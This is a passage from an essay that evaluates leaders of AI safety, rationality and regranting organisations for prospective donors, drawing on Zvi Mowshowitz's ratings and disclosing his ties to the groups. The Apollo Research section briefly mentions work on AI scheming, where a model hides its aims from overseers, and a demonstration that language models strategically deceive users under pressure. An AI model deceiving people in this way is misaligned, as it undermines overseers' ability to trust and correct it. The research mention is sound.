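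Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus with Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden. Mowshowitz names three researchers who praised the group highly, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. He also cites evidence that it has influenced research agendas at top AI companies, and says he confirmed in 2025 that all of this still held.

Because he gives names, donors can ask the endorsers what they liked. They can also see that Hubinger is one of Timaeus's advisers, so his praise isn't independent. Kosoy's praise is more persuasive. She works on a very different approach and runs a group that was also looking for donations, so she had little to gain by sending donors to Timaeus.

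Paul Riechers and Adam Shai's Simplex studies how inference breaks down inside models. Mowshowitz is "not as high on them" as on Timaeus. He mentions "reliable indicators" that they will do good work, but doesn't say what these are or who supplied them. He rates both groups High, so donors have to read his comments to learn that he prefers Timaeus.

### Adam Gleave, Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann and Marius Hobbhahn

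Adam Gleave's FAR.AI does interpretability and other alignment research, and helps new projects get started. It takes what Mowshowitz calls a hits-based approach, trying many ideas in the hope that a few big successes make up for the failures. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right way to do research. In 2024 he had confirmation that FAR.AI was "doing the real thing", but admitted it was secondhand. He dropped that admission from the 2025 entry but kept the Medium rating. He makes no complaint about Gleave in either year, so the rating probably reflects how little he had checked.

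Transluce's heads, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, want to build specialized superhuman systems for understanding and overseeing AI. The group was new in 2024, and Mowshowitz had confirmed only that the team was credible. By 2025 it had 14 people and what he considered a solid track record, and he raised its rating from Low to Medium. He expected it to find interesting things but was skeptical of the larger plan on technical grounds. He said he had not done nearly as much investigation as such a big bet would need.

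Mowshowitz's advice on Transluce depends on the size of the gift. The two heads' record is a decent reason for a modest donation, but someone considering funding a large part of the plan needs an expert who can judge whether it would work, and he doesn't claim to be one.

Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers. Mowshowitz considers this work one of the most likely sources of "fire alarms", findings that would make people take notice. His example is Apollo's presentation at a UK safety summit, which showed that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure.

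In 2025 he added that he could verify that Apollo's people are "the real deal" and linked to two papers that Apollo had suggested. Much of the rest is unchanged from 2024, including a remark that the group's first year seemed to have gone well. That leaves donors with an early demonstration and a verification he doesn't explain. Hobbhahn may well deserve the High rating, but a donor would do better to ask a researcher outside Apollo about its recent papers than to rely on this entry.

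### Tamsin Leake, Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake's Orthogonal is one of the few groups still working on agent foundations, the mathematics of a controllable AI, now that MIRI has dissolved its team. According to Mowshowitz, Orthogonal thinks that AI will probably become far more capable quite suddenly and that most other alignment research is a waste of time.

Mowshowitz has funded Orthogonal himself. He calls it "a long shot worth trying" because its work might really help if it succeeded, and rates it High. The rating reflects whether the bet is worth making, so he can give a High while expecting the group to fail. But in both posts he says his sources are less enthusiastic than they used to be, and he names neither the sources nor any result. FAR.AI got a Medium despite better reports from sources, so his preference for unconventional research seems to explain much of Orthogonal's High.

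Readers of the 2024 post disagreed about whether Leake's group was competent at mathematics. One seconded the recommendation, vouched for the people in charge and hoped to work there someday. Another had lost interest after deciding they were badly confused about basics such as expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Such confusion would be a serious failing in a group whose whole plan is mathematical, but the critic admitted this impression was more than a year old.

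Someone replied that Orthogonal had changed a lot for the better, and that its remaining oddities were mostly private shorthand that made the work hard for outsiders to follow. Both accounts could be true, since unexplained shorthand can make sound work look confused and can also hide real confusion. Nobody in the exchange quoted any of the mathematics. A donor could ask Leake for a recent result in standard notation and show it to a mathematician with no connection to the group.

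## Judging the heads of funders, training programs and groups close to Mowshowitz

Mowshowitz has consulted for the Secure AI Project and given money to Orthogonal, but he has closer ties to other groups on his lists. He runs one, sits on the board of another and relies on a third to help arrange funding for his work. Donors should check for ties like these before weighing anything else he says about a leader. The table shows the main ties he declares, with the leaders and confidence levels from the 2025 post.

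| Organization | Leader, 2025 post | Confidence, 2025 | Mowshowitz's tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balsa Research | Zvi Mowshowitz | High | His own organization |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | Zvi Mowshowitz | High | His own blog |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy | High | Long relationships with everyone involved; his writing appears on its site LessWrong |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Anna Salamon | High | Board member |
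| Good Ancestor Foundation | Colby Thompson | High | Helps arrange funding for his work |
| Manifund | Austin Chen | Medium | Gives out grants through it |

Five of the six are rated High, compared with fewer than half of all the groups in the post. Bias could explain that, but so could Mowshowitz choosing to get involved with groups he already thought were good. He writes that he is on CFAR's board because he thinks it is a worthwhile use of his time and because Salamon asked him.

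### Is disclosure enough?

Mowshowitz makes these ties easy to find. He begins his comments on Lightcone and CFAR with them, and puts his own two entries under the heading "Organizations that Are Literally Me". If he left these groups out, donors would lose his opinion of the ones he knows best. He has been involved with CFAR since people were first discussing whether to create it, and few outsiders could describe it as well.

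But donors can't tell from a disclosure how much to discount the praise. In the Good Ancestor entry, Mowshowitz writes that one way he knows the foundation makes good decisions is that it keeps helping to fund his work. He tells readers to take the conflict into account, but those who aren't already fans of his work learn nothing about Thompson from that funding. The rest of the entry is mostly about plans, such as archiving data and building an emergency satellite system, though Mowshowitz also credits the foundation with granting millions of dollars to others.

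Some of these groups also have ties to one another. CFAR used to be Lightcone's umbrella organization, Lightcone helped build the software for SFF's grant rounds, and its new grant platform takes applications from Manifund. A donor who asks someone at one of these groups about another may not get an independent opinion.

Some critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, think such circles are its main problem. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that AI safety funding is a way to spread money around a self-selecting community. He notes that Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grantmaker, put nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants into long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. These totals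 reflect the movement's priorities, but they aren't evidence that grantmakers are funding their friends. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, even refused to fund Lightcone, which is at the center of this community. The criticism applies better to Mowshowitz's list, since people he has known for years run his top pick.

Disclosure is probably enough for a small gift. Before making a large gift to any group in the table, a donor should consult someone who knows the group's work and has no tie to it.

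### Oliver Habryka, Lightcone Infrastructure

In his 2024 fundraising post, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka calls Lightcone the primary infrastructure provider for the AI safety community and the rationality community, a loose movement of people who try to think more clearly. Lightcone runs two discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. It also runs Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that hosts conferences and visiting researchers.

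All this costs about $3 million a year, some of which the venue earns back. Mowshowitz believes Lightcone could make excellent use of more than ten times that. He suggests it could pay off Lighthaven's mortgage and buy the surrounding buildings, partly as protection against neighbors, who he says can cause a lot of trouble in Berkeley. Donors who care about LessWrong but not real estate should ask Habryka what their money would pay for.

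Lightcone's money problems in 2024 had causes other than the quality of its work. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, had sued it. According to Mowshowitz, the suit made it very difficult to raise money until the two sides settled, and the settlement was expensive. He also reports that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone even though Open Philanthropy's own recommenders found the group highly effective. If so, their view is the best outside support for Habryka in either post. Mowshowitz doesn't explain the refusal. Open Philanthropy may have been worried about something other than the work, such as its own reputation, so a donor should ask Habryka about it.

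In 2024 Lightcone was one of 33 groups rated High. A year later Mowshowitz called it his "current top pick across all categories". He warmly praised Lighthaven, which he considers by far the best event venue he has ever seen, but gave little new evidence. The competition had also changed, because the AI Futures Project, one of his favorites in 2024, no longer needed money.

Mowshowitz listed Raymond Arnold and Ben Pace as leaders of Lightcone alongside Habryka in 2024, but only Rafe Kennedy alongside Habryka in 2025, and he doesn't comment on the change. Habryka had already run Lightcone for seven years by 2024 and is listed in both posts, so the case for Lightcone still depends mainly on him.

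Habryka now also helps donors choose grants through Lightcone Commons, Lightcone's grant platform. Donors can read the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. They can choose grants themselves or follow evaluators they trust. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

Suppose one donor gives $3 million in a round, another gives $1 million, and both want to fund a $100,000 project. The first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. Donors also pay a 5% fee, which adds $3,750 to the first donor's bill. Of that, $2,250 goes to Lightcone Commons and $1,500 to evaluators.

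Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors allocate to them. This rewards persuasiveness as well as good judgment, and donors can't easily tell the two apart until they see how the grants turn out. Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, has published a report on what it funded in its first round. Donors can use the report to judge the platform by its choices and to see how much of the money went to groups with ties to Lightcone.

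In his post of December 1, 2026, Mowshowitz follows Balsa's fundraising letter with an update on his top picks that focuses on Lightcone Commons. Where these picks differ from those in the 2025 post, donors should use the newer ones.

### Who runs Balsa Research

Balsa Research wants to repeal the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between US ports to American ships. Mowshowitz names himself as its leader in both posts, but Jennifer Chen has done most of the work. In the December letter, she writes that Balsa was mostly a one-person operation from June 2023 until May 2026, and that Mowshowitz "pitched in with advice and fundraising".

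A donor to Balsa is therefore relying largely on Jennifer Chen, whose work is public. In late 2025 Balsa used tracking data to study all 93 ships that qualify under the Jones Act over two months. The following March, after war closed the Strait of Hormuz, an unusually broad waiver let foreign ships carry petroleum products between US ports. Balsa repeated its study and found that the American ships stayed fully busy while dozens of foreign tankers entered the trade. This is good evidence against the fear that foreign ships would take work from American ones. But it covers only petroleum during an oil crisis, and demand may be lower in a normal year.

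Balsa typically raises about $100,000 a year. It received $280,000 in 2025, which let it hire a maritime policy analyst in Washington, and now it wants $650,000. About $250,000 would keep it mostly as it is, with a part-time editor. The rest would roughly cover two more analysts and someone to draft legislation. Jennifer Chen admits that Balsa doesn't yet have the credibility to win over defense-minded legislators, and wants the next hire to have a defense background.

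The letter also quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, which expects its global health and wellbeing grants to produce at least $1,000 of benefit, by its own measure, for each dollar spent. Matthews calculates that by this standard Coefficient Giving would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early. That values ten years without the law at about $170 billion. At the same price, Balsa's $650,000 would have to raise the chance of early repeal by about 0.4 percentage points. Even that small increase may be hard to achieve, because people have been trying to repeal the law for a century without success. The calculation is also an argument for repeal, so donors still have to decide whether Balsa can make it any more likely.

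Mowshowitz has little to gain financially from a High rating for Balsa. He wrote in 2025 that he didn't intend to take pay from it unless it received much larger donations meant for that purpose or given with that understanding. But his reputation and his hopes for repeal are at stake, so a donor should discount the rating.

### Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn, Thomas Larsen and Caleb Parikh

Mowshowitz funded no regranters through SFF, but he thinks they can save other donors time and make small, well-targeted grants. The leaders named here are from the 2025 post, so donors should check that they still hold those jobs.

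Mowshowitz would choose SFF itself, led by Andrew Critch and Jaan Tallinn, for a large donation, because the applicants and recommenders are already doing the work and each round has room for more money. He rates it High, but he has been a recommender three times and so is not a neutral judge. SFF doesn't accept ordinary donations. A partner has to contribute at least $250,000 to a round, and SFF is especially looking for Americans who can help fund 501(c)(4)s and other political organizations.

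Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which usually makes grants in the low six figures. Mowshowitz raised the fund's rating from Medium to High in 2025. Other SFF recommenders thought highly of Larsen's ability to judge projects, and Larsen's group had told Mowshowitz about its plans in confidence, which made him more enthusiastic. Donors can't check those plans, but they can look at which projects the fund has backed.

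The fund is a spinoff of the Long-Term Future Fund, where Caleb Parikh is one of several managers. The parent fund makes grants of four to six figures, mostly to individuals, and Mowshowitz rated it Low both times. He found "at least a decent hit rate" in its list of grants, but he couldn't tell whether its process was accurate or fair, whether it favored insiders, or whether some people took the money and did nothing. He said he wasn't calling the fund bad. He didn't know whether it was, and he doubted that its managers knew either.

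These doubts are reasonable, but most of them could apply to any regranting fund, including Larsen's. The main difference is that people Mowshowitz trusts vouched for Larsen, while he doesn't comment on how well Parikh judges projects. A donor could ask Parikh how many grants go to people the fund's managers already know, and how many grantees finish what they proposed. Mowshowitz also thinks a gift to this fund strengthens the formal institutions of effective altruism, which some donors will want to do but he doesn't.

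### Austin Chen, Manifund

Austin Chen's Manifund gives individuals budgets to grant as they choose. According to *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, it borrowed this model from the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's charitable arm, and planned to give out about $2 million in the program's first six months. Mowshowitz rated Manifund Medium in both posts. He thought donors were essentially paying people to keep trying new ways to allocate money, and trusting the individuals they selected. He is one of those individuals and invites donors to let him regrant their money.

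Both ratings predate Austin Chen's most controversial decision, which was to hire Caroline Ellison. She ran FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda Research, and served a prison sentence for her part in the FTX fraud. Chen announced the hire in September 2026. Chen and Carol (2026) explain in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that she would develop the funding platform and research how to direct philanthropic money. Ellison had used the pseudonym "Carol" for two months while supporting Manifund's users.

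Austin Chen wrote that he believes in redemption, and that Ellison had admitted her faults and worked to make FTX's creditors whole. He also felt a "keen debt" to the FTX Future Fund, which had funded his earlier company and the retreat that drew him into effective altruism. Piancey (2026) reported in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* that Manifund hired Ellison during a dispute with FTX over $1.5 million. The hire led to a backlash. Chen had wondered beforehand whether the hire could "blow up quite badly", according to Toon (2026) in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*.

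Hiring someone after prison is defensible, and Ellison may be good at this job. The pseudonym is harder to defend, because Manifund asks people to trust it with their money, and for two months some of them dealt with a person convicted of financial fraud without knowing who she was. Donors who care most about openness should count that against Austin Chen, even if they approve of the hire.

The dispute with FTX may matter more to Manifund's survival. Such a case can badly hurt fundraising even when it ends in a settlement, as happened to Lightcone. Before giving to Manifund itself, a donor should ask how much unrestricted money it has and what it would do if it lost the case.

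### New money from AI company staff

Mowshowitz's prediction that AI company staff would soon have money to give now looks right. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the company now employs new billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists or at least curious about the movement. Shultz thinks this is bad, but it could bring the groups on Mowshowitz's lists far more money than they have had before.

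This strengthens the case for regranters in some ways, because many of the new donors have demanding jobs and little time for research. Letting a regranter decide would also protect them from constant requests for money, as SFF does for Tallinn.

But these employees can often judge technical research themselves, and Mowshowitz wants them to compare notes with people they trust. He worries that they will leave too many decisions to big institutions, and that large foundations will often "capture" the money. More money could also make a regranter's average grant worse, since a fund whose budget suddenly doubles may have to support applicants it ranked lower. He already wondered whether the Long-Term Future Fund's marginal grants were much less effective than its average ones.

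Regranters are therefore most useful to employees who are short of time or want to give outside their own field. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic probably needs less help from Larsen or Parikh in choosing an interpretability group.

### The heads of training programs

Mowshowitz calls programs that train people or place them in AI safety work "talent funnels". In 2024 he was broadly skeptical of giving them priority, because good organizations already lacked money and he saw no shortage of talented people for them to hire. He thought the ability to put those people to work was scarce, so he made an exception for leadership and management training. He said a strong program to train managers would be very interesting to fund, but he didn't name one.

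Mowshowitz was less skeptical of training programs in 2025, because more money was on the way and he thought AI companies might hire every strong safety candidate they could find. That demand also worried him, since a program might train people who go on to make AI more capable. He still guessed that training got more than its ideal share of funding, and he advised donors to choose programs that take care not to become funnels for the AI companies.

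The field's leaders were spread thinly. In 2024 Cillian Crosson led both Talos Network, which places fellows in policy organizations, and a fellowship program for journalists, now the Tarbell Center. By 2025 Chiara Gerosa led Talos and Crosson was concentrating on Tarbell. Mowshowitz lowered his rating of Talos from Medium to Low and raised Tarbell's from Low to Medium. He doesn't link the ratings to the change in leadership, and two cases prove little, but this is what one would expect if good managers are hard to replace.

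AI Safety Camp, where people learn by working on a concrete project, is the training program Mowshowitz would fund first. Both posts list Remmelt Ellen, Linda Linsefors and Robert Kralisch as its leaders, and he rated it High. He calls it the "gold standard" for this kind of program, mostly because everyone tells him it's great. It needs less than about $250,000, so a small donor can make a real difference.

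MATS, led by Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, pairs people who are new to AI safety with research mentors. Mowshowitz also hears that MATS is very good at what it does, and in 2025 he called its recruits outstanding. He still rated it Medium both times. He has no complaint about Kidd or Smith, so the lower rating seems to reflect his doubts about training as a priority. His evidence gives donors who don't share those doubts little reason to prefer the camp, except that MATS needs much more money.

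Anna Salamon's CFAR teaches people to reason better. Mowshowitz says it went many years without running workshops, partly because of unspecified safety concerns and a need to reorient. The workshops have resumed, and he finds much of the new material interesting. Salamon also leads the Bramble Center, a spinoff that runs workshops on practical courage and on building relationships. He also rates it High because he thinks she and the others involved should get the chance to try, although he "absolutely" lacks high confidence that it will succeed.

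Both ratings depend heavily on his trust in Salamon, whom he has known for years. As a board member he shares responsibility for CFAR, so he isn't the right person to reassure donors about its past. Donors should ask Salamon what the safety concerns were and what has changed, and talk to a few people who attended the new workshops. They could also ask her how she divides her time between CFAR and the Bramble Center.
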